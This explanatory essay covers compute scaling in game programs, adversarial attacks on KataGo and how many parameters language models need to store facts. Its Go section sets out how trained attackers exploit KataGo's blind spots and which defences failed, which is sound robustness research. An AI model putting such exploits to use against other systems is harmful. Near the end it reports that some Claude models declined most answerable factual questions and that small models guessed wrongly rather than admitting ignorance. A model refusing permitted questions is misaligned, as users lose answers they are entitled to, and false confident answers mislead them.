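Hex can be played on boards of different sizes, which makes it useful for measuring how the computation a problem needs grows with its size. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other, and set the rating scale so that perfect play counts as 0 Elo. The reference for perfect play was MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

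For each board, Jones took the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. He calls this the compute frontier, and one formula fits all seven boards:

rating = 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400

The formula applies to ratings from that of random play, which he fits as 570 − 270 × board size, up to 0, which is perfect play. Setting the rating to 0 gives the compute needed to play perfectly.

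| Board | Bits to describe a position | Training compute for perfect play | Largest network tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 14 | 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP | 4 layers of 2 neurons |
| 5×5 | 40 | 7 × 10^12 FLOP | 8 layers of 16 |
| 7×7 | 78 | 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP | 8 layers of 512 |
| 9×9 | 128 | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP | 8 layers of 1,024 |

Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about seven. Jones also says that the compute needed to improve on random play at all rises fourfold per step, but his published coefficients give a figure closer to twofold. From the smallest board to the largest, the description of a position grows ninefold, while the compute needed for perfect play grows more than 100,000-fold.

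Going from an 8×8 board to a 9×9 board raises the compute sevenfold. That is steep, but the 17 added cells allow up to 3^17, or about 129 million, times as many arrangements of pieces, so the networks must be learning patterns that hold across many positions.

The frontiers on small boards also predicted those on larger ones, and the prediction error shrank quickly as Jones added boards to the fit. If the formula held for a 19×19 board, perfect play would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That extrapolation goes far beyond his data, and a program can beat people without playing perfectly.

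Within one board size, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two games in three. Jones points out that a very crude model gives the same result. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins, a player with twice the compute wins two times in three. He treats the agreement as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games.

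Board size also affects how much hardware is needed to play. Jones found that a network with half a million parameters plays 9×9 Hex perfectly and needs about 500,000 operations per position. The ELF OpenGo network has about 20 million parameters and needs 4,000 times as much arithmetic per position. Jones trained a perfect 9×9 player in just under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

Jones then varied how far the finished programs searched. With each tenfold increase in training compute, he could cut the compute used during play about 15-fold without weakening the program. This is about half the saving implied by Ord's summary, which combined Jones's study with a later one. These savings end once there is no search left to remove. Jones tested searches of up to 512 positions, and at 15-fold a step, a little over two tenfold increases in training compute would eliminate a search of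 that size. The program would then run its network once per move, and only a smaller network could reduce its compute further.

Hex has very simple rules, and Jones wonders whether the smooth curves are specific to it. Nobody knows what would correspond to board size in a lawyer's work.

### Common and rare positions

Games are also compact in that some positions come up again and again. Under Zipf's law, the n-th most common item in a collection, such as a word in a book, has a frequency proportional to 1/n^α, where α is often close to 1. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that the positions AlphaZero-style programs reach when they play themselves follow this law, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0.

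Some positions occur far more often than others mostly because the game branches. Suppose a game offers seven moves at every turn and the players choose at random. The starting position occurs in every game. Each of the 7 positions after one move occurs in one game in 7, each of the 49 after two moves in one in 49, and each of the 343 after three moves in one in 343. When positions are ranked by frequency, those ranked 9th to 57th are each about seven times as common as those ranked 58th to 400th. On a logarithmic chart of frequency against rank, real rules and skilled play smooth these steps into a nearly straight line.

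Neumann and Gros wanted to test a theory of why language models improve so regularly as they grow. According to the theory, a model learns separate small tasks, the most common first, and each takes up a fixed amount of its capacity. If the tasks' frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent α above 1, the avoidable error of a network with N parameters is proportional to 1/N^(α−1). With α = 1.1, halving that error would take about 1,000 times as many parameters, because the network would have to store so many more rare tasks.

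In Connect Four, the networks learned positions in the order the theory predicts, judging the most common ones best and rarer ones worse. Larger networks did better overall. But the error rose smoothly as positions ranked lower in frequency, instead of jumping suddenly as the theory predicts, perhaps because board positions aren't independent tasks.

The common positions were also the hardest. They come early in the game, when a huge number of continuations are possible, and the time an exact solver needed fell exponentially with frequency rank. A game program can therefore save computation by storing judgements of the common, difficult positions in its network and using search for the rare, easy ones when they arise. General work doesn't allow this division, because a rare disease or a seldom-used programming language is no easier to work out on the spot than a common one.

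The pattern broke down in two of the four games Neumann and Gros studied: checkers and Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. Both games end when one player has nothing left on the board, so the number of possible positions grows and then shrinks, and nearly empty boards recur in a great many games. In Oware, none of the hundred or so most common positions were end positions, but more than 80% of those ranked just below them were.

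The larger Oware networks evaluated these end positions better and the openings worse. The largest one improved on openings at first, then lost some of that improvement. The gain on endings doesn't make up for the loss on openings, since even a crude search can handle an ending. According to Neumann and Gros, chess and Go don't have this problem because their games usually finish with many pieces or stones still on the board.

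They suspect that openings are easier to forget because an opening's value shifts as the players improve, while an ending's value stays fixed during training. Deleting late positions from the training data didn't stop the forgetting. The experiment does show that the mixture of training examples can determine whether extra parameters help at all. Ruoss and colleagues found something related in chess, where their network solved more puzzles when it trained on all positions equally often than when it trained on them as often as they occur in human games.

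### Games that lack some of the properties

Harder games make it possible to ask which property matters, because each lacks a different set. The table gives the hardware used for training.

| Game and first strong program | Simulator | Reward | Hidden information | Size of state | Outside knowledge | Training hardware, then and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five, 2018–19 | The game itself, slow | Winning, plus hand-designed rewards | Unseen parts of the map | About 16,000 numbers at a time | No human games | 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores in 2018, more by 2019; OpenAI's rerun took about a fifth of the compute |
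| StarCraft II: AlphaStar, 2019 | The game itself, slow | Mainly winning | Unseen parts of the map | Hundreds of units with many attributes | Recorded human games | 32 TPUs for each of about a dozen agents, for 44 days; a 2020 successor reported about a tenth of the compute |
| Stratego: DeepNash, 2022 | Exact and fast | Winning | 40 concealed pieces | 92 squares | None | Millions of dollars' worth; in 2025, 16 GPUs for a week and 4 for four days |
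| Diplomacy: Cicero, 2022 | Exact for moves, none for talk | Final score | Other players' plans and private messages | A map and many messages | Human games, ordinary language | A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, plus planning; no clear comparison since |
| NetHack: 2021 competition | Exact and fast | Points, or finishing the game | Unexplored levels, unidentified objects | One screen, plus the memory of earlier ones | A great deal | Hand-written programs did best; no clear comparison since |
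| Generals.io: 2026 | Exact, 43 million frames a second | Winning | Unseen parts of the map | Up to 529 squares with armies | None | Four GPUs for seven days |

Stratego is the clearest example of a game without small positions. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it meets one of their own. More than 10^33 arrangements are possible, so the hidden information comes to about 110 bits. In two-player Texas hold'em poker, an opponent can hold 1,326 different hands, or about 10 bits. The best poker methods do a calculation for every possible hand, and Stratego has far too many arrangements for that.

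DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, did not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the game has too many possible arrangements for existing search methods to work. DeepNash reached human-expert level and, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ranked third on the website where it competed, but the best players remained stronger.

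Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which brought search back by using sampling, as described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). After training Ataraxos through self-play, they trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples plausible arrangements from this network, simulates how play might continue after candidate moves under each arrangement, and shifts its choice towards the moves that do well. In match games, it simulated 1,000 continuations per move in about 1.3 seconds. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and one loss.

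The newer Stratego program's self-play training had about 1/500 of the earlier system's compute cost and used 1/30 of the games and 1/100 of the training examples. The whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train and was stronger than the earlier one. The saving was larger than KataGo's in Go and took about three years to achieve. Stratego's tree of possible games is 10^175 times larger than Go's, so the size of that tree is evidently a poor guide to how much hardware a program needs.

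Hidden information doesn't prevent compute migration. The same techniques set a record in two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, with a hundredth of the compute used for the previous record. The low-compute programs each use a simulator that runs on the graphics card itself. Sokota and colleagues aimed for about 10 million board updates a second, and they limit their conclusion to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

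Generals.io, an online strategy game, supports the same reading. Players expand their territory across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, seeing only the squares next to their own. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program with 15 million parameters that learned only from winning and losing against its current self. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The paper's simulator reaches 43 million frames a second on one GPU, about 4,900 times the peak speed of the earlier simulator on a 64-thread processor.

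Even so, the reward alone wasn't enough at first, because two random players almost never capture each other's bases. The researchers started training with the bases a few squares apart and moved them further apart as the program improved. Developers can do this with a game, but it is harder to see how they could put a three-month project's goal within two steps of its start.

Unlike chess and Go, the board game Diplomacy has seven players, who form alliances and negotiate before they move. In a two-player game with one winner, a program can look for a strategy that holds up against any opponent. When players can also gain by cooperating, a program trained only by playing itself may settle on habits and signals that people don't share. Meta therefore trained its Diplomacy program, Cicero, on human games and messages, and it finished in the top tenth of regular players in an online league.

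The dungeon-exploration game NetHack has a fast, exact simulator and a result that a program can check, but in a 2021 competition, hand-written programs beat those that had learned to play. A game can last tens of thousands of turns, and successful human players usually know a lot about the dungeon from written guides. Simulators and checkable rewards are evidently not enough when the reward comes late and the useful knowledge comes from outside the game.

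### Whether the expensive games resisted or people stopped trying

The evidence is mixed for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the usual examples of games whose programs never came to run on ordinary hardware. OpenAI reported that it could retrain its Dota program from scratch with its final methods, using about a fifth of the original compute, and that the new version beat the old one in 98% of games. StarCraft Commander, a 2020 program that defeated grandmasters, used an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar, according to its developers. These are respectable savings for a year or two of work, after which most of the effort moved elsewhere.

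There are ordinary reasons why chess and Go have small, strong programs while StarCraft II and Dota 2 lack them. Millions of chess and Go players want a strong program at home, and volunteers have improved such programs for decades. Few people need a champion Dota team on their laptop. Publishers also keep changing the rules of both video games, which makes it hard for a program to maintain its level of play. Researchers can also choose a game that needs less computing. Straka and colleagues recommend Generals.io partly because, unlike StarCraft II or Dota 2, it is simple enough to train a program on a single GPU. Their program is superhuman and needs little hardware, but it plays a simpler game, so it doesn't show how far the hardware needs of StarCraft II or Dota 2 programs would fall.

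Chess and Go are famous partly because their programs came to need much less hardware, so a list of famous cases will overstate how often this happens. That weakens the argument that general AI's hardware needs will shrink too. The choice of examples weakens the opposite argument just as much. A game without a program that runs on modest hardware might really need a lot of hardware, or it might have had nobody working on it for five years. In 2024, Stratego would have been one of those games.

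Some of the games that take the most compute to learn also take much less to play. DeepMind said in 2019 that an early version of AlphaStar ran on a single desktop graphics card. Training it took a data centre because the game has a large state and hidden information, but the finished program was still fairly small, as in Go.

### One network for each game

All these programs are narrow, often narrower than their reputation suggests. Jones trained separate networks for each size of Hex board. Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces and another to move them because, as Sokota and colleagues explain, a single model would have to serve two unrelated tasks. The two networks worked best with different designs and training settings. Barrage, a variant of Stratego with eight pieces a side, got its own program.

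A program with a single narrow skill needs less hardware than a general one, but the difference may be smaller than one would expect. Suppose general ability consisted of 1,000 separate skills, each as large as the Generals.io network. Together they would have about 15 billion parameters and take up 31 gigabytes, which a single well-equipped workstation can hold. Only one or two would run at a time, so they would need little more arithmetic than one skill does. On these numbers, needing many game-sized skills would not be an obstacle to migration.

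The argument's weak point is its assumption that each skill is as small as a game and can be separated from the others. IBM's quiz system Watson had a single skill and still needed a roomful of servers, because that skill consisted largely of knowing things. General work also mixes skills within one task. Somebody negotiating a software contract uses law, arithmetic, knowledge of the product and a sense of what the other side wants, sometimes all in one sentence. A thousand isolated networks could not do that without another system to combine them, and we can't estimate the size of that system from board games.

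### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Narrow programs can have gaps even within their one skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained only to beat KataGo. Each one plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, learns only from its own moves, and uses KataGo's network to predict the replies when it looks ahead. It can query that network but can't see its parameters.

The first attacker tricked a version of KataGo that didn't search into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.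 KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo when the program searched 4,096 lines of play per move, well beyond what it needs to beat any professional. At 10 million lines, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72%. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the attack to beat several other leading programs.

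KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. The second defence was a nine-round contest in which attacker and defender took turns training. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The table combines these results with those of the original researchers.

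| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate (lines KataGo's side searched per move) |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Ring | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) |
| Ring positions in practice, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) |
| The same, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| The same, December 2023 | "Gift": KataGo gives away two stones | 91% (512) |
| The same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% (65,536) |
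| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the series | 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Transformer network | Ring, retrained | 78% (65,536) |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work. The attackers had different amounts of training, so comparing the rows gives only a rough ranking of the defences. All the defences stopped the attacks they had trained against, and some made new attacks take more computing to develop. None stopped a new attacker that had enough training, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can easily explain to a beginner.

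Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a better result with a network that mixes the two designs, which cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games by the original attacker, and Tseng and colleagues also found fixed attacks like this one easy to defend against.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes these weaknesses. A program that plays only against itself may never see the positions it misjudges, because neither side plays the moves that lead to them. Ataraxos, which plays a different game, provides a little evidence against this. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks and 20 games to find a weakness, but he won only once. He was searching by hand, though, and no one has reported training another program to exploit Ataraxos.

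The vulnerability doesn't seem to result from shrinking, since it also appeared in KataGo's largest and best-trained networks, and no one ran this kind of attack on the 2015 cluster. Since about 2020, a program on a home graphics card has been able to beat any professional who plays normally, but withstanding an opponent who knows the trick takes more computation per move, where it is possible at all. Against the defender from the nine-round contest, the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. For the undefended KataGo of 2022, even an hour of search per move wasn't enough to withstand the attack.

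An Elo rating hides this, because it is calculated on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. Here the amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur.

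## How many parameters knowledge needs

A thousand networks the size of the Generals.io one, each for a different skill, would fit on one workstation, but that estimate leaves out the knowledge of the world that a general system needs. Game programs need little of it. A Go program, for example, can work out almost everything it needs from the rules.

The rules of chess and Go fit on a page, and anyone with a training program and enough chips can regenerate a strong network from them. But a fact such as the year a particular bridge opened doesn't follow from any rules. If every record of it disappeared, no amount of hardware would recover it, so a system that answers from memory has to store it.

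Kolmogorov complexity measures this difference. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A Go network has low Kolmogorov complexity because a few pages of rules and training code are enough to reproduce one. The shortest program that produces a list of random digits is about as long as the list itself. A list of people's birthdays is much closer to the random digits than to the Go network.

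### Legg's theorem

In 2006 Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a theorem that seems to extend this principle from facts to ability in general. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence once it stops making mistakes for good, and it may use unlimited time, memory and data. If a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

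K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

Legg's proof takes a predictor p that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n and builds a sequence that p always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of p's prediction, so if p first predicts 0, the sequence starts with 1. The program that generates this sequence is just p with a short instruction to flip its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Because p can't learn this sequence, it must be more complex than n, which means p's own complexity must be at least close to n. Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly more complex than n exists, so this lower bound is almost exact. He concluded that very powerful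 general predictors, and learning agents that depend on prediction, are necessarily complex.

The theorem gives little support to Hanson's side of the 2017 exchange, because it implies little about useful ability. It rules out a simple predictor that learns every sequence up to a high complexity, but a simple predictor can still learn many very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated the beginning, and a slightly longer program learns any endlessly repeated string.

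The sequences that require a complex predictor are too hard for anyone to compute in practice. Legg showed that one short, fixed predictor eventually learns any sequence whose first n digits some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. Nobody could run this predictor for long either, because it tries every program up to length n for 2^(n+1) steps each. But because it exists, the theorem sets no minimum program length for predicting anything that an ordinary process might generate.

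The theorem also counts only the program the predictor starts with, not the memory it may use to reread the whole sequence before each guess. A system on a phone can't reread the internet before each word, so whatever it learned in training has to be in its parameters.

The number of parameters in a network limits how many facts it can store. A network with N parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bN) possible states. Facts that carry M bits of information could have turned out in 2^M ways, and a network that has memorised them must end up in a different state for each. So b × N must be at least M, whatever the network's design or training. At 16 bits per parameter, a network can store at most 16 bits of knowledge per parameter. Only experiments can show how close trained networks come to this limit.

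### Measuring storage per parameter

Nobody knows how many facts a body of real text contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people whose details they could count. Each person has a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer, and a place of work that follows from the employer. A program picks the details at random and writes them up in varied English sentences. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns, so one person's details carry

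log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 + log₂ 2 ≈ 47.6 bits

and the name adds a few more.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models from scratch on biographies of as many as 20 million such people. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored, then divided that number by the model's parameter count. The result was about 2 bits per parameter for networks of different sizes, shapes and designs. The models could also answer questions about the people, so they had done more than memorize the biographies.

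Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact in training to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit. Useless text in the training data could reduce storage much more. When only one token in eight came from the biographies, models stored a twentieth as much about people whose biographies appeared 100 times, though the loss was only 1.3-fold with 1,000 exposures. Marking each biography with a special token, as a web address might mark an encyclopedia article, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Real training text contains a lot of useless text, so existing models probably store well under 2 bits of useful fact per parameter, and developers with cleaner data could fit more facts into the same network.

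Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small networks on random strings and got a higher figure. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704 bits. No string helps to predict another, so a network can beat chance only by memorising. The researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the network's predictions, and counted the reduction from 704 bits per string as the amount the network had memorised.

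The amount stored rose with the number of strings until the network was full, then levelled off. A network with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Networks trained with 16-bit parameters stored about 3.5 bits per parameter on average. Using 32 bits raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the extra precision added no storage.

One experiment required networks to find a person's employer in answer to a question, and the other required them to recite a string. The first task probably needs better-organised storage, which may explain part of the gap between 2 and 3.5 bits per parameter. Both figures come from small networks trained only on the test material, and a real model also has to fit grammar and reasoning into its parameters.

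Morris and colleagues put the overall capacity of a model at 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. One such model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which left room for about one bit per 500 tokens, so it had to discard nearly all the detail. When the researchers trained networks on real text instead of noise, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and then began to learn patterns that many passages share.

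### A billion records

Suppose a system has to know a billion records of 50 bits each, about the size of the record for one invented person. Together they contain 50 billion bits, which would take up 6.25 gigabytes on a disk. At 2 bits per parameter, a network needs 25 billion parameters to store them, about 900 times as many as AlphaZero has.

The memory a model needs to store knowledge depends on how many bits each parameter occupies. Developers often save memory by quantizing a model, which means rounding its parameters after training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits lost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut the knowledge stored to 0.7 bits per parameter.

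| Assumption | Parameters for a billion records | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits stored, 16-bit parameters | 25 billion | 50 GB |
| 2 bits stored, rounded to 8 bits | 25 billion | 25 GB |
| 0.7 bits stored, rounded to 4 bits | 71 billion | 36 GB |
| 1 bit stored (100 exposures), 16-bit parameters | 50 billion | 100 GB |
| 3.6 bits stored (the rate for random strings), 16-bit parameters | 14 billion | 28 GB |

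Storing a fixed number of facts takes more memory with 4-bit rounding than with 8-bit rounding, because going from 8 bits to 4 halves the memory per parameter but loses more than half of the stored facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, and a better one might change this result. In every row, the network needs at least four times as much memory as the records alone. But a billion records is a lot of knowledge, and a workstation could hold most of these networks.

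A mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, saves arithmetic but little or no memory. The inactive experts still hold facts, so they have to be in memory. One such network with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time and stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary network of the same total size.

### Running the same layers several times

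A network could also do more with its parameters by using them repeatedly. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the Ouro models, which pass each token through the same stack of layers up to four times. With 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, they match ordinary models of 4 billion and 8 billion on most benchmarks. But looping did not increase the number of facts a parameter can hold, so it does not reduce the number of parameters needed to store knowledge.

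The researchers repeated the invented-people experiment with networks of 1 to 40 million parameters, some ordinary and some looped. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter.

Looping did help the networks use what they had stored. In one test, networks had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing intermediate steps, replacing each result with its remainder after division by 23. On expressions with 24 operations, a two-layer network scored 7.5% when it ran its layers once and 78% when it ran them six times. An ordinary 12-layer network, which does as much computation as the looped network but stores six times as many layers, scored 34.8%. On MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects, extra loops helped much more in subjects that need reasoning than in those that need knowledge.

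Looping resembles search in a game program because both use extra computation to make up for a smaller network. This works for skills, but extra computation can't replace the parameters that store facts.

### Rare facts and model size

Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI (not Allen-Zhu's co-author) looked for the same limit in real models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). His test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the year a certain museum opened, or a little-known computer scientist's research field and one of that person's papers. Such answers are partly predictable. A founding year probably lies between 1500 and 2025, so the model has to store about 9 bits for it instead of the 32 that an arbitrary number might need.

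Li used six existing models of increasing size to divide the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's model answers it correctly and the next smaller model doesn't. The top tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

| Tier | Model that defines it | Parameters | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7 |
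| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not published | 8 |
| 7 | None | – | 2 |

Li then tested 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy, averaged over the tiers, rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation. By his fitted line, a model with 7 billion parameters answers about 38% of the questions, one with 70 billion about 53%, and one with 700 billion about 69%. An earlier study he cites found that within a single family of models, size accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on rare facts.

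Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Part of the difference is due to the narrow range of the active counts, but the result agrees with the experiment on invented people.

Extra computation barely helped. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Thinking added 2.3 points on average. Most of the gain was in the middle tiers, and there was none in the hardest. Thinking sometimes helps a model find a fact it has stored, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored.

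The slope is steady because people write down some facts far more often than others, roughly as Zipf's law describes, and a larger network has room for rarer facts. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) had already found that larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word, and that models are more likely to reproduce passages that appear in it more often.

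Whether a model learns a particular fact depends on how often that fact appears in the training text. For the best-known places and institutions in Li's test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47%. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. People mention a famous bridge thousands of times, but few of those mentions include the year it opened. A small model may therefore seem well informed about a subject but still lack its details.

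A small model may also not indicate when it lacks the relevant knowledge. When Google's smaller Gemma models couldn't answer a question in the three hardest tiers, they gave a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time instead of responding "I don't know."

### Whether newer models store facts more compactly

The Densing Law, a proposed regularity, holds that the ability of language models per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If it applied to facts, a newer model should know far more than an older one of the same size. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by fitting

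accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

so that β₂ measures the gain per month at a fixed size. The Densing Law predicts a β₂ of 0.0129, or about 15 points a year. The measured value was 0.0013, under 2 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033.

The interval includes both zero and slow progress. At the measured rate, the parameters needed for a fixed score would halve about every three years, and at the top of the interval, about every 14 months. The result rules out the Densing Law's rate for facts, but doesn't show that storage has stopped improving.

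Scores on tests that involve more reasoning rose much faster. Li used developers' published scores to estimate the monthly gain at a fixed model size on four other tests.

| Test | What it asks | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions in many subjects | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
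| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 10 | 0.03 points |

At that rate a model of fixed size gains about 24 points a year on GPQA, so people who follow such tests see rapid compression. Results on SimpleQA, the closest thing to a second, independent test of stored facts, are consistent with Li's, but ten models are too few to settle much. Developers also choose which scores to publish, and some may train their models on material that resembles the better-known tests.

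### The disputed size estimates

Companies such as OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their best models, and the first version of the paper, from April 2026, attracted attention for estimating them. Li used his fitted line to estimate that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

In May 2026 two independent researchers reran his code and found two serious problems. That version deducted marks for wrong answers, so a small model that guessed a lot could get a negative score on a hard tier. According to the paper, negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This inflated small models' scores and made the fitted line too flat, so a few extra points at the high end produced an enormous size estimate. The researchers also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, often because two scientists or places shared a name.

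Correcting both problems lowered their estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They warned against trusting the new number too. They thought the size of the change showed how much such estimates depend on arbitrary choices.

Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He also reported that estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule. The revised paper drops the deduction for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and estimates 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

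Some of the revised estimates are still implausible. They imply that Anthropic's Claude Opus shrank from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li thinks the later versions decline to answer more often, and his scoring can't distinguish declining from not knowing the answer.

This dispute doesn't undermine the finding about compression over time, because the finding uses only models of known size and doesn't extend the line to secret ones. The two critics tested it by allowing for differences between developers and between model families, leaving out the models that define the tiers, and running the numbers with and without the scoring error. The monthly gain always stayed within 0.004 of zero, and 0.004 is about a third of the gain the Densing Law predicts. The gain was slightly negative in the first version and slightly positive in the revised one, as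 one would expect of a number close to zero. The critics added that the result covers only factual recall, which the Densing Law was never meant to describe.

The cause of the flat trend is less certain. Newer models may refuse more questions, which would hide any improvement in what they know. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on the revised test and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, largely because Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier. Neither was among the open-weight models in the fit, but more frequent refusals could also have lowered the scores of some that were.

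Developers may also have had little reason to train small models on obscure facts, such as the founding dates of provincial museums. If so, the trend reflects their priorities as much as a physical limit, and a company that wanted a small, well-informed model could store more facts per parameter, at least until the model held 2 to 4 bits in each.

### Watson on one graphics card

The best evidence that programs can need less hardware even when they need a lot of knowledge comes from comparing IBM's Watson with a smaller model. In 2011 Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* using 90 servers and a collection of about a billion documents. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model that takes up 9 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, on the show's clues. The model correctly answered 67.0% of 529,939 clues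 from 41 seasons, in under five hours on one workstation graphics chip. Watson's figure for all clues was 75.4%.

These percentages come from different questions and different scoring. Watson's percentage is for the clues in its own contest, where it could choose when to answer. It was right on 94.1% of the clues it attempted. The small model had to answer every clue, and a program marked its answers by comparing their wording with the official response, a method that rejects some correct answers. Noever and McKee estimate that a more lenient judge would add 3 to 5 points. With such a judge, on a balanced sample of 1,384 clues, the same model scored 71.5% and a 19-gigabyte model scored 73.9%, so a single machine now comes close to Watson's level.

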